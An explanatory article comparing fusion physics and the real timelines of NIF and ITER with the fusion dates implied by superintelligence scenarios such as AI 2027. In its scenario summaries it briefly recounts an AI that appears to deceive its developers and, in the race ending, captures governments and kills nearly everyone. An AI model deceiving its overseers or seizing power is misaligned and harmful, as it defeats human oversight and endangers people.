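# Fusion power in superintelligence scenarios compared with real fusion programs

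## How a fusion plant would make electricity

Fusion power is electricity made from the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they join into heavier ones, the process that heats the sun. Physicists have tried to control fusion since the 1950s, first in government laboratories and more recently in private companies as well. They have made fusion happen in many machines, but none has yet supplied more electricity than it used.

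In some scenarios about superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task), fusion plants arrive within a year or two of the AI, as robots and factories multiply quickly. How plausible this is depends on what has delayed fusion so far. If physicists mainly lack the right design, better thinking could produce a working plant soon. But some parts take years to make, one of the fuels hardly exists in nature, and some tests take a fixed amount of time. Distinguishing these delays requires some basic physics.

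### The reaction and the heat it needs

The easiest fusion reaction to achieve joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and is called D-T fusion. Deuterium is plentiful in water, but tritium is radioactive and is so scarce that a plant would have to breed its own. The two nuclei form a helium nucleus and a neutron, which together weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the lost mass becomes 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. Each reaction therefore releases less than three trillionths of a joule, so a plant producing a gigawatt of heat needs about 3.5 × 10²⁰ reactions every second.

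Each deuterium-tritium (D-T) reaction gives 3.5 MeV to a helium nucleus and 14.1 MeV to a neutron (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*). At fusion temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of bare nuclei and loose electrons. The helium nucleus is charged, so it can stay in the plasma and heat the fuel around it. The neutron has no charge and flies straight out. Neutrons therefore carry four-fifths of the energy into the surrounding structure, which has to turn it into useful heat while they slowly damage it. The plant then uses this heat to boil water, much as a coal plant does.

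The fuel must be hot because nuclei repel each other, and only very fast ones come close enough to fuse. A plasma also cannot keep itself hot below 4.3 thousand electronvolts (keV), or about 50 million degrees Celsius, because its electrons radiate energy away faster than the helium nuclei can supply heat. Increasing the density does not lower this temperature, since heating and radiation both grow with the square of the density.

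Real plasmas leak heat in other ways too. The energy confinement time, τ, is how long the plasma would take to lose as much heat as it holds. A plasma with n fuel nuclei per cubic meter at temperature T holds 3nT of heat per cubic meter, so it loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ. The helium nuclei heat it at a rate that grows as n² and, between roughly 100 and 200 million degrees, about as T². In that range, the ratio of heating to loss is therefore roughly proportional to n × T × τ, which physicists call the triple product.

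Wurzel and Hsu calculate that an ideal plasma at 160 million degrees produces as much fusion power as the heating power it absorbs when its triple product reaches 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³. Ignition, where the helium nuclei keep the plasma hot without outside help, requires a triple product about six times as high. Density and confinement time can be traded for each other, but neither can be traded for temperature. In their 2025 update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu advise readers to check the temperature in any triple-product claim. MagLIF, a pulsed experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, passed 10²¹ keV·s/m³ at only about 30 million degrees, far too cold for the gain that such a number would suggest.

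### Three ways to hold the fuel

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields keep a thin plasma off the walls while particle beams and radio waves heat it. Kim Budil, who directs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, called this "low and slow" fusion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). The plasma is only a few millionths as dense as air, so it has to hold its heat for a second or more. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, should hold heat for 3.7 seconds. The record ratio of fusion power to heating power in a tokamak dates from 1997, when the Joint European Torus (JET) in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating. Physicists have known since 1982 that a tokamak plasma abruptly holds its heat better once the heating passes a threshold, but a model that reliably predicts the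 threshold arrived only this year, according to *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026).

Pulsed compression starts with a small plasma and squeezes it within millionths of a second, using magnetic fields or a collapsing metal shell, which raises its density and temperature together. The squeeze has to finish before the heat escapes. The Canadian company General Fusion ran one campaign that used explosives to collapse the chamber. In the best shot, compression took 139 microseconds, but the electrons held their heat for only about 50. The electron density rose almost two-hundredfold, yet the nuclei warmed only from about 7.0 to 7.3 million degrees, according to figures collected by Wurzel and Hsu. Several companies are trying to do better. Helion uses pulsed compression with a different fuel, and Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research and manufacturing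 campus in Albuquerque in August 2026, according to NNSA (2026), the US nuclear weapons agency.

Laser fusion relies on the fuel's own inertia to hold it together. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF), 192 laser beams enter a small metal can and heat its inner walls until they glow with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a capsule inside the can, the recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward, and the center becomes hot enough to ignite the colder fuel around it. The fuel is more than a hundred billion times denser than ITER's plasma and stays together for about a tenth of a billionth of a second. Most of the energy is lost before it reaches the fuel. According to Hurricane (2024), the 300–400 megajoules (MJ) in NIF's capacitors yield 1–1.9 MJ of laser light, 150–250 kilojoules of X-rays at the capsule, and 10–20 kilojoules in the fuel. "Direct drive" leaves out the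 can and shines the lasers on the capsule. This could be more efficient, but small differences in brightness between beams can leave an imprint that spoils the implosion, as *Laser Processing for Energy Applications* (2026) explains.

### Four milestones

News reports often run together four achievements that lie decades apart.

First plasma means that a new machine has made a plasma and held it for a moment. It shows that the vacuum, the power supplies and, in a tokamak, the magnets work together, and it requires no fusion. Dozens of machines have reached first plasma since the 1950s.

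The plasma gain, Q, is fusion power divided by the heating power delivered to the plasma. When Q is above 1, the fusion reactions release more energy than the heating system delivers. For lasers, the equivalent is the fusion energy from one shot divided by the laser energy that hits the target. NIF first passed 1 in December 2022, with 3.15 MJ from 2.05 MJ of light. Its record, set on April 7, 2025, is 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ, a gain of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). In the spring of 2026, laser fusion was still the only approach to have passed a gain of 1, according to *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026). Private companies are much further back. Proctor (2026) reports in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* that the highest neutron count any of them has announced is 1.27 trillion in one shot, by Fuse Energy Technologies. Even if every neutron came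 from a D-T reaction, the shot released less than four joules of fusion energy.

A plant produces net electricity when it sends out more electricity than it consumes. Nobody has achieved this, and NIF's record shot shows that an experiment can have Q above 1 and still be far from it. *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (Thomas, 2022) puts the lasers' electricity use at about 300 MJ per shot, and *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) gives more than 300–400 MJ. The record shot therefore released fusion energy equal to about 3% of the electricity it used, and a steam turbine would have recovered perhaps 1% as electricity. The same shot had a gain of about 400 if one counts only the 20 kilojoules that reached the fuel as input. All of these figures are correct, so a claim of "gain" means little unless the input is specified. Gizmodo's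 *Record-Breaking Fusion Lab More Than Doubles Its 2022 Energy Breakthrough* described NIF as an experiment that "gives back more energy than it takes in," which is true only of the target, not the whole facility.

The last milestone is a plant that runs reliably and pays for itself. According to *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* (2026), this depends on quantities that records set in physics experiments don't measure, such as how much energy can pass through the inner wall before it wears out and the cost of each fuel target relative to the energy it yields. At NIF's 8.6 MJ a shot, a plant producing a gigawatt of heat would have to fire about 116 times a second, and in 2022 Budil was still asking whether NIF could ignite a capsule more than once a day. Larger yields would reduce the rate to a few shots per second, but *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) lists powerful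 lasers that can sustain such a rate as an unsolved problem, along with cheap targets and precise target delivery. Arjun Makhijani notes on Arjun's Science and Democracy Blog that NIF's diamond capsules took months of labor to make, and a power plant would use more than a hundred million targets a year.

### The break-even condition

How large must Q be for net electricity? Let a plant draw one unit of electricity to heat its plasma, and let a fraction *a* of it arrive. Fusion then releases Q × *a*. The heating energy does not vanish either, since it leaves the plasma again as heat, so the total coming out is *a*(Q + 1). If a fraction *b* of that becomes electricity, the plant gets back *ab*(Q + 1). This exceeds the one unit it started with when

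Q > 1/(*ab*) − 1.

In a steam plant with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, the product is 0.2, so Q must be above 4 for the plant to generate more electricity than its plasma heating uses. If the heating draws 100 megawatts of electricity, 50 megawatts reach the plasma, and at Q = 4 fusion adds 200. The steam cycle turns the resulting 250 megawatts of heat into 100 megawatts of electricity, all of which goes back into the heating. Nothing is left for the grid or for the plant's own magnets, pumps and refrigerators. If this equipment draws 20 megawatts, the threshold rises to Q = 5. At Q = 10, the same plant generates 220 megawatts and can sell the 100 that remain after it supplies the heating and the other equipment.

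Wurzel and Hsu derive the same condition and list typical efficiencies for each route. Putting their values into the formula gives the middle rows below. The last row uses NIF's record shot, with 300 MJ of electricity as input and a hypothetical steam plant.

| Plant | *a* | *b* | Q needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam plant worked above | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Magnetic confinement | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
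| Pulsed compression | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Future laser plant | 0.1 | 0.4 | 24 |
| NIF as built | 0.007 | 0.4 | about 360 |

A commercial plant has to do better than break even. As a rule of thumb, Wurzel and Hsu want *a* × Q to reach at least 10, which means a Q of about 20 for magnetic machines and 100 for lasers. By the break-even formula, a machine could break even at a Q of only 0.17 if it recovered 95% of the energy leaving the plasma as electricity and sent 90% of its input into the plasma. Steam cannot recover that much. Direct conversion from charged particles might come closer, but D-T fuel puts most of its energy into uncharged neutrons.

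Only 10–15% of NIF's light goes into imploding the target. *On modeling energetic electrons in laser fusion plasmas* (2026) calculates that if direct drive used all the light for this, a shot with a gain of 2.5 would have had a gain of 25, just past break-even for a future laser plant. The arithmetic is reasonable, but it assumes that a capsule lit directly by lasers would implode as evenly as one driven by X-rays. The best published direct-drive result, from the much smaller OMEGA laser at Rochester, is about 900 joules of fusion energy from 30,000 joules of light.

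### The parts of a plant, and what delays them

A D-T plant is a chain, and its parts have to work in roughly this order:

1. Magnets, lasers or capacitor banks confine or crush the fuel inside a vacuum chamber.
2. Injectors supply the fuel, and heating systems bring it to temperature.
3. The plasma reaches the required triple product and stays there, or does so again on every shot.
4. The inner wall withstands heat and neutrons, and an exhaust system removes the helium.
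5. A lithium-bearing blanket stops the neutrons, turns their energy into heat and breeds tritium for the next load of fuel.
6. Coolant carries the heat to a steam turbine and generator.
7. Maintenance crews or robots replace worn parts quickly enough that the plant spends most of the year running.

The order matters because engineers cannot fully test the later parts until the earlier ones work. For example, fully testing a blanket requires a strong and steady source of fusion neutrons.

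Delays anywhere in the chain come in three kinds. A cognitive bottleneck is a delay that better design, prediction or control would remove with existing equipment. One example involved NIF's capsules, whose diamond shells contain a little tungsten to keep X-rays from heating the fuel too early. The tungsten used to sit in a thin layer with abrupt edges. *Mix mitigation by continuous capsule doping in high-performance implosions* reports detailed simulations suggesting that those edges caused much of the mixing of shell material into the fuel, which lowers the yield. Designers proposed fading the tungsten in and out gradually. The new capsule produced 5.0 MJ in February 2025 and 8.6 MJ in April, from about the same laser energy that had produced 3.15 MJ in 2022. The design does not explain the whole increase, because Livermore attributes the jump between the two 2025 shots to a better-made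 target and better laser delivery.

A fabrication bottleneck is a delay set by how fast people or machines can make, join, inspect and install parts. NIF has one in its final optics, which debris from the shots has been damaging. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that the staff understand the damage and have demonstrated solutions. They still had to cut the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ while crews rebuilt the 32 worst-affected of its 192 one-ton optics modules. The other 160 will take a few more years. Late funding made the problem worse, but rebuilding the modules would have taken time even if the money had arrived earlier.

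A physical bottleneck is a delay caused by the rate of a natural process, the supply of a material or the time an experiment takes. NIF's laser glass has to cool for hours between shots, and a better understanding of plasma physics would not make it cool faster. Testing whether a wall material can survive years of neutrons takes even longer. A different machine may avoid a physical bottleneck. For example, a laser that uses fast-flowing gas instead of glass would not need hours of cooling, but someone would have to build it.

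## What superintelligence scenarios say about fusion

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most widely read stories about superintelligence, with millions of readers according to Rodriguez and Cox. It devotes only two words to fusion power. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, as it automates its own research. In October 2027 the company has to decide whether to keep using an AI that seems to be deceiving it, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the AI. In the "slowdown" ending, where fusion power is mentioned, it goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read.

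### One line in the slowdown ending

In this ending, OpenBrain has a model by February 2028 that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The United States and China announce special economic zones, where AI plans production and governments waive the usual permitting rules. Superintelligence arrives in April. By May the zones are running, mostly as factories that make robots and industrial machinery. The "2029" chapter opens with robots becoming commonplace, followed by "fusion power, quantum computers, and cures for many diseases."

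The ending's main text has nothing else on fusion. It gives no capacity, machine type or fuel, so a reader cannot tell whether it means one tokamak supplying a town or thousands of plants. The sentence that mentions fusion has no verb of its own, and taking the verb from the previous sentence would make fusion power "commonplace" in 2029. That would require reaching the last of the four milestones described earlier, a plant that runs reliably and pays for itself, and then building many more. On a looser reading, fusion power has only arrived, and a single plant producing net electricity would be enough.

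The dates still imply that fusion power comes roughly 9 to 20 months after superintelligence, counting from April 2028 to January 2029 at the earliest and December 2029 at the latest. Counting from February, when the earlier model could already have begun on a design, adds two months. The upper end is uncertain. The line just before the 2029 chapter is "Over the next few years, the world changes dramatically," so some of the developments listed under 2029 may belong a little later.

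The scenarios do not explain why fusion should come so soon. In February the AI model estimates that, if people deployed it aggressively, it could advance civilization by decades in a year or two. By May the AIs have made "decades of design progress." The likely reasoning is that if fusion is a few decades away, and AI can compress decades into a year or two, fusion should arrive in about 2029. This assumes that all technical progress speeds up together, and it works for fusion only if the remaining decades of work are mainly design.

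AI 2027 puts AI's power demand in 2026 at 38 gigawatts worldwide and OpenBrain's at 6. It gives no such figure for fusion, and nothing later in the story depends on fusion. The mention of fusion was probably meant to show how fast technology in general was moving, and it would be a mistake to read its date as the result of a separate estimate.

### Solar panels in the race ending

The main text of the race ending of *AI 2027* doesn't mention fusion. Superintelligence comes four months earlier in this ending, in December 2027, and the AI has more time and fewer restraints. By mid-2028 its copies, which think much faster than people, have lived through the equivalent of a century. By early 2030 its factories have filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. It spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with more factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone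 with biological weapons. By 2035 it has launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space to build rings of satellites around the sun.

In the scenario, an AI that has been superintelligent for two years, and has captured the governments that might have stopped it, spreads solar panels over the land. Fusion may simply have been left out, so its absence does not mean it was expected to fail. But solar panels suit the growth in the scenario. Factories already make them in huge numbers, and each one produces electricity as soon as someone connects it, so a fast-growing economy can add them a few at a time. A note on growth lists solar panels among the things that the new factories would make before the robots' demand outgrows what human suppliers can provide.

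The other energy source they name is fission. In both endings China builds its largest data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

### How fast the robots multiply

Fusion in 2029 is plausible only if the scenario is also right about how fast robots could build things. The scenario describes a robot economy, in which AI-directed robots build and run factories, mines and power plants that in turn produce more of the same.

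Kokotajlo and colleagues base their estimate of robot production on car manufacturing. American factories make about a million cars a month, and they estimate that if OpenBrain bought and converted a tenth of those factories, it might make 100,000 robots a month. In the slowdown ending, the company starts doing this in February 2028 and expects production to reach a million a month by the middle of the year, counting humanoids, vehicles and assembly-line equipment together. In the race ending, production doesn't reach that rate until the end of 2028, even though superintelligence arrives earlier. The half-year gap suggests that these dates are rough estimates.

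By this point, design no longer limits the robots. "The bottleneck is physical," the authors write, because people have to buy and assemble the equipment, and to make and transport the machines. The delay is mostly in fabrication, and they expect superintelligent management to shorten it. AIs would watch workers through their phones and tell them which piece to install where, while other copies tracked every supplier's deliveries. As a precedent, the authors cite Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's statement that Elon Musk had built one of the world's largest data centers in about a tenth of the usual time. They take this with a "massive grain of salt," and add that they would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

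Management of this kind would help most where crews are idle because a part is late or an instruction was unclear. A data center is a favorable case because its chips, racks and cables already come off production lines. Much of a fusion plant consists of parts that nobody has yet made in quantity, and no site manager can install them until factories exist to make them.

The authors estimate that the robot economy, once going, would double in size about every year if it had to supply itself, and faster if it traded with the human economy. Their historical model is the Second World War, when governments converted car factories to make planes and tanks. Today's economy doubles about every twenty years, and fast-growing countries such as China have sometimes doubled theirs in less than ten. A car factory today produces roughly its own weight in cars within a year, so perhaps a fully robotic economy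 could copy itself in that time, as long as raw materials held out. Plants and insects can double in weeks and bacteria in hours, so the authors think the robot economy could double far faster than once a year. In their scenario, growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, over a few years, which would cut a doubling time of twenty years to seven or eight months.

The argument relies heavily on the comparison by weight, which is loose. A car factory makes cars, but copying the factory would take presses, paint lines and a building, all of which come from other industries, as do the steel, glass and chips in the cars. Whether the entire supply chain could copy itself in a year depends on its slowest link, which cannot be inferred from one factory's output. Grass and bacteria prove that fast self-copying is physically possible, but they do it without having to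 make industrial materials such as steel.

Even if the projected growth rate is right, economic growth alone would not make fusion a working industry by 2029. With a doubling time of one year, an economy grows by a factor of 1.7 in nine months and 3.2 in twenty. With a doubling time of seven and a half months, the factors are about 2.3 and 6.3. A few times as many factories would help to build a plant that engineers already knew how to build, but fusion machines have never produced net electricity. To meet the 2029 date, the AIs would also have to finish the design and testing almost at once, and the first plant would have to be built within months.

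AI 2027 allows for the time that experiments take in AI research. By September 2027 in the scenario, 300,000 copies of an AI each think about fifty times as fast as a person, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold because they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Developing robots still requires some real-world trials, though far fewer than human engineers would need. The scenario makes no such allowance for fusion, where a single experiment may require a new machine.

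### What kind of forecast this is, and how its dates have moved

*AI 2027* describes itself as an attempt at "predictive accuracy", not a recommendation. Its race ending was written first, as the continuation that seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending came from returning to the branching point and asking what would most likely leave humans in control. The line about fusion appears in the slowdown ending, so it is a conditional forecast in the ending considered less likely. *AI 2027* also warns that its uncertainty increases substantially after 2026 and that AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than it describes, and the 2029 chapter builds on that uncertain forecast.

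The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates later. In November 2025 it added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any cognitive work people can do), and that its median estimates were somewhat later even when it published its first scenario. In July 2026 it released a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not stepped in. If fusion power followed 9 to 20 months later, it would arrive between late 2030 and the summer of 2032. The later date for superintelligence gives no new reason to believe that interval.

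### *AI 2040* and the growth it allows

The second scenario makes a different kind of claim. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction," though one that the group considers plausible enough to aim for. The United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence until 2040 and use the time to learn how to control it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, told Semafor that "We're not exactly de-growthers," and the numbers bear this out. World output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that a reader quotes beneath the launch post. (The footnote has "200x orders of magnitude," an obvious slip, since it goes on to give the rise in average personal wealth as about 200 times.)

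A 200-fold rise in ten years means doubling about every 16 months. Rodriguez and Cox describe growth as "roughly doubling every year," but an economy that doubled every year for a decade would grow about a thousandfold. Either way, the growth comes before superintelligence and under an agreement that limits robot production. Rodriguez and Cox think it would be faster without those limits.

The launch post contains nothing about fusion or the source of energy for this growth. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay about the proposal, mentions electricity because giant data centers use entire power plants' worth of it, which makes them hard to hide from inspectors. An economy 200 times as large would need much more energy unless it also became vastly more efficient. Whatever supplied that energy would have to grow at close to the same pace for ten years, so the choice of source would matter more here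 than in a scenario that ends in 2030.

### A slower build-out in "A History of the Future"

L Rudolf L's "A History of the Future, 2025–2040," published in early 2025, is best read as an illustration. It describes how things might go if current trends in AI continued, using deliberately concrete guesses. The scenario has no single date for superintelligence. By about 2030, its AIs are incomprehensibly superhuman at mathematics and code but still roughly human-level at long tasks with no clear measure of success.

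Of these scenarios, this one deals most directly with the difference between thinking and building. Around 2030 intelligence is abundant, but nobody has found a way to turn it into seemingly magical physical progress. In the late 2020s robotics advances about twice as fast as it would have without AI, and the main obstacles are physical, human and legal. OpenAI delivers about 15,000 household robots in 2029 and reaches a rate of a million a year in late 2031. The world ships about 40 million humanoid robots in 2033. Energy and land are harsh constraints in these years, mostly because of regulation.

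After that, growth becomes explosive. Robots do the work of about a billion people in 2035 and of 4.5 trillion in 2040, doubling about every five months, compared with every year in the race ending. The author never explains what powers them. In 2025, the US government makes it easier to build power plants, especially nuclear and gas, and by 2034 robots can install solar panels. No fusion power stations appear, but in 2037 the United States and China fire weapons with fusion engines at each other's factories on Mars. AI diplomats reach a settlement while the weapons are still accelerating, so the engines shut down early and the weapons miss the planet and fly into interstellar space.

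A missile-defense system is a better guide to what the author might expect of fusion. Superhuman AIs design this large system around 2030, and it is fully working by 2034, which the author presents as fast. Those four years are more than twice the longest interval that the slowdown ending implies for fusion power, even though missile defense starts from technology that already partly works.

### Arguments about the speed of building

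Readers have criticized the pace of construction in such scenarios as both too fast and too slow. One reader of L Rudolf L's scenario found it too slow, saying that AI progress seemed to "mysteriously decelerate around 2030." L Rudolf L replied that AI research keeps accelerating in the story, but that the AIs sometimes have to run expensive experiments. He added that little else is limited by a lack of intelligence, so people barely notice when the AIs get smarter. The reader accepted that such bottlenecks exist but expected them to matter much less. The reader estimated that within a year or two the robot economy could be growing at a rate comparable to that of grass.

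The two agree on the obstacles but disagree about how far superhuman AIs could invent their way around them. A defender of fast growth in the same discussion pointed out that Tesla's factories of the early 2020s took about a year to build and about a year to produce their own weight in cars, and argued that technology closer to the physical limits should do far better. That argument is reasonable for cars, which companies have been learning to mass-produce for more than a century. Fusion has no equivalent of the Tesla factory, so any forecast date for fusion has to include the time needed to get the first one working.

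Skeptics of a rapid build-out point to how long industrial companies take to grow. One noted that SpaceX, founded in 2002, was only now reaching a stock-market listing, while younger software companies such as Facebook had become household names nearly a decade earlier. This skeptic expected an industrial robotics company started today to mature around 2040. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the timing of a listing depends on when the owners want to sell shares, which may be long after the rockets work. SpaceX also grew with human engineers and ordinary permits, both of which the scenarios remove. Another reader asked whether the rapid build-out depends on several unstated, interdependent assumptions. This objection applies especially to fusion, because a long delay in any one part of a plant holds up the rest.

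*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of economic calculations from 2026, defends rapid growth more carefully. It starts from today's industrial production methods and replaces the human workers with robots and AI. It concludes that resource limits and construction delays, even combined, could not prevent rapid growth once machines did all the work. On this view, economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen.

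The series nevertheless supports a slower start than the one in the race ending. A later installment estimates that energy production would take roughly four years to double for the first time, because only a small part of American industry makes the machines and buildings that other industries use, and this part would have to expand first. The second doubling would take about half as long. The calculation assumes that every industry keeps its present techniques, so none of this growth comes from fusion. The calculation therefore supports the claim that a robot economy could grow quickly, but it does not show whether fusion would be ready to contribute.

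The table lists what each scenario commits to. Only the slowdown ending puts a date on fusion power.

| Scenario | Superintelligence | Fusion power | Energy sources named |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | April 2028 | 2029, with no quantity | Fusion; fission at Tianwan |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | December 2027 | None in the main text | Solar panels; fission at Tianwan |
| *AI 2040*, launch post | 2040, or 2030 without an agreement | Not mentioned | None |
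| "A History of the Future" | No single date; superhuman at mathematics and code by about 2030 | No power plants; fusion engines on weapons in 2037 | Nuclear and gas in 2025; solar panels by 2034 |

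## ITER and the time it takes to build a large tokamak

ITER, the tokamak under construction in southern France, has the longest public record of any attempt to build a fusion machine on the scale of a power plant. Its seven members (the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) began work on the site in 2006 and plan to start running the machine on deuterium and tritium in 2039. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, fusion power arrives 9 to 20 months after superintelligence. Whether that interval is plausible depends partly on how much of ITER's 33-year timeline is due to mistakes a better planner would have avoided, rather than work any builder would have to do.

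The members want ITER to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10, in pulses of 400 seconds. The helium nuclei would then supply 100 megawatts of heat to the plasma, twice as much as the heating systems. No tokamak has held a plasma that mostly heats itself. ITER will also test ways of breeding tritium. It will not generate electricity, and the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) describes it as primarily exploratory science.

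### A starting date that moved from 2016 to 2034

| Date of plan | First plasma or start of research | Full plasma current | D-T operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | 2016 | – | – |
| 2011 | 2019 | – | – |
| 2012 | 2020 | – | – |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2036 | 2039 |

The early dates come from the timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. They are a little uncertain, since the Congressional Research Service reports that the original plan was to finish construction in 2016 but start experiments only in 2020. The later dates come from the press summary of the current plan, Baseline 2024 (ITER, 2024).

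ITER's start has slipped nine years, from 2025 to 2034, but its later milestones have slipped less. Full current is now planned three years later than in the 2016 plan, and D-T operation four years later. The plasma planned for 2025 would have carried 100,000 amperes, less than 1% of the full current, in a machine without its exhaust system or the blocks that shield the vessel. Years of further assembly would have followed. The new plan installs those parts first. ITER expects to reach a Q of 10 in 2044. *Fusion research in a Deuterium-Tritium tokamak* (2025) gives a later date for D-T plasma than ITER does, late 2041 or 2042 at the earliest.

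ITER's assembly is running ahead of plan. The core of the machine is a ring of nine modules, each as tall as a five-storey building. Crews lowered the seventh into place on November 25 and 26, 2026. Its sides cleared the neighboring modules by less than five centimeters, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). In July, ITER (2026) moved the expected installation date for the ninth module from December 2027 to mid-2027, and its assembly manager now hopes for early spring.

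Estimates of ITER's cost rose from €5 billion in 2001 to about €15 billion in 2010, and Baseline 2024 added another €5 billion. According to ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation*, nobody can give a firm total because the members contribute mostly finished parts, and most of their governments do not have to publish what the parts cost. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power*, reports that European auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, while Voltgrid News repeats a figure of €22 billion for the whole project. The two figures must cover different costs.

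### Seventeen years of magnets

ITER's strongest magnets use niobium-tin, a superconductor that liquid helium must cool to within a few degrees of absolute zero. Before ITER, the world made about 15 tonnes of niobium-tin strand a year. ITER needed almost 700 tonnes, which would have taken more than 45 years at that rate. Nine suppliers in six of the ITER members' territories expanded production to a peak of 100 tonnes a year and finished in about eight years, according to *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (2025) by Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general.

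Other firms then twisted the strand into cable, put the cable in steel jackets and wound it into coils. Eighteen D-shaped coils, each about 16.5 meters tall and weighing over 300 tonnes, surround the plasma. Some of the ring-shaped coils are 24 meters across, too wide for public roads, so Europe built a factory for them on the ITER site. The magnet work took about 17 years and ended in 2025.

This was a fabrication bottleneck. More strand factories and winding lines working in parallel would have reduced the time needed, and an economy of fast-multiplying robots might supply them. Better thinking would have helped mainly by leading to a different magnet design, as it has at Commonwealth Fusion Systems for SPARC, a much smaller tokamak with stronger fields. A second ITER could use the same suppliers, but making its strand at 100 tonnes a year would still take seven years.

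However, the magnets do not explain the recent delays. The last D-shaped coils reached the site in December 2023, only a year later than planned in ITER's *2020 Construction Update* (2020). The same schedule had the cryostat, the vacuum chamber around the machine, closing in December 2024, but ITER now plans to close it in March 2033.

### Parts that did not fit, and pipes that cracked

Each of the nine modules combines a 440-tonne section of the vacuum vessel with two magnet coils and a thermal shield, a set of cooled panels that keeps heat away from the magnets. The sections come from Korea or Europe, the panels from Korea, and the coils from Europe and Japan. A defective part delays the rest of its module, and ITER had defects in two kinds of part at the same time.

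Manufacturers weld each section of ITER's vacuum vessel together from four segments, and welding distorts steel. On the first three sections delivered, the distortion exceeded the limits along the edges where neighboring sections would meet, so the automated welding tools could not reach or work properly. Engineers have long known about welding distortion, and better prediction might have kept it within limits. But once the sections were built, the repair was slow manual work. Welders built up metal along the edges by hand, and then crews milled it to size with portable machines that ITER had to develop for the job.

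The thermal shields had a less familiar fault, which was cracking in their pipes. Before silver-plating the panels, workers cleaned them with hydrochloric acid, and some chlorine stayed behind in tiny pockets beside the pipe welds. It slowly corroded steel already stressed by bending and welding. In November 2021, helium tests revealed leaks in a panel delivered a year and a half earlier, and investigators found cracks up to 2.2 millimeters deep. ITER's *Key components to be repaired* traces the fault to how the designers had attached the pipes, which made it impossible to wash the chlorine out. Any of the panels' roughly 23 kilometers of piping might have been cracking, so ITER decided to replace the pipes.

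The shield is the clearest cognitive bottleneck in ITER's history. Even a better designer could have spotted the problem in the drawings only by already suspecting that acid would lodge in those particular gaps. A cheap test panel, left to age before production began, might have exposed the problem, but the cracks took months to form, so the test would also have taken time.

The two repairs overlapped, so their durations cannot be added. ITER lowered its first module into the pit in May 2022, later lifted it out and took it apart, and had no module back in place until April 2025, almost three years after the first attempt. Some of this delay was avoidable even without better welding, because engineers already knew about the misshapen edges when they lowered the module. Abreu and Pitts (2026), in *Status of ITER*, say the cracked pipes would have left the finished tokamak inoperable, so finding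 them in 2021 saved far more time than repairing them took.

Even without the defects, the ring would probably not have been complete three years earlier. Europe's five vessel sections arrived between October 2024 and the autumn of 2026, the last of them shortly before October 5, when World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported its delivery. Assembling a module takes about six and a half months, so even with perfect parts the ninth module could hardly have gone in before the spring of 2027, about when ITER now expects it. Europe's manufacturers might have worked faster if the assembly hall had been waiting for them, so the delays caused by slow manufacture and by repair are difficult to separate.

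### The regulator, the pandemic and the wall

France's nuclear safety regulator, ASN, ruled in 2013 that ITER could not weld the first two vessel sections together, an irreversible step, until it had proved certain safety points. ITER asked for permission in March 2020. In its report for 2021, ASN found that the design of the vessel and its equipment had not advanced far enough, and in January 2022 it declined to give permission. *The next step in ITER licensing* (Perrier, 2022) lists what ASN wanted: more modeling of the concrete slab under the machine, a fuller account of radiation levels around the building, and evidence that the welding would work on the misshapen edges.

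It is hard to say how much the hold delayed ITER. Gilles Perrier, who headed ITER's safety department, wrote in February 2022 that it had not affected the assembly schedule. Later that year Alain Bécoulet, another senior ITER official, expected it to delay assembly by a couple of months, according to Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear*. Then the repairs stopped assembly anyway. In October 2025 Barabaschi was still planning to submit a safety file on the vessel in 2026, which the regulator would need before it could authorize the welding. ITER now intends to weld all nine sections at once, so welding can't start until the last module is in place. If permission comes by then, the hold will have added little or no delay beyond the repairs.

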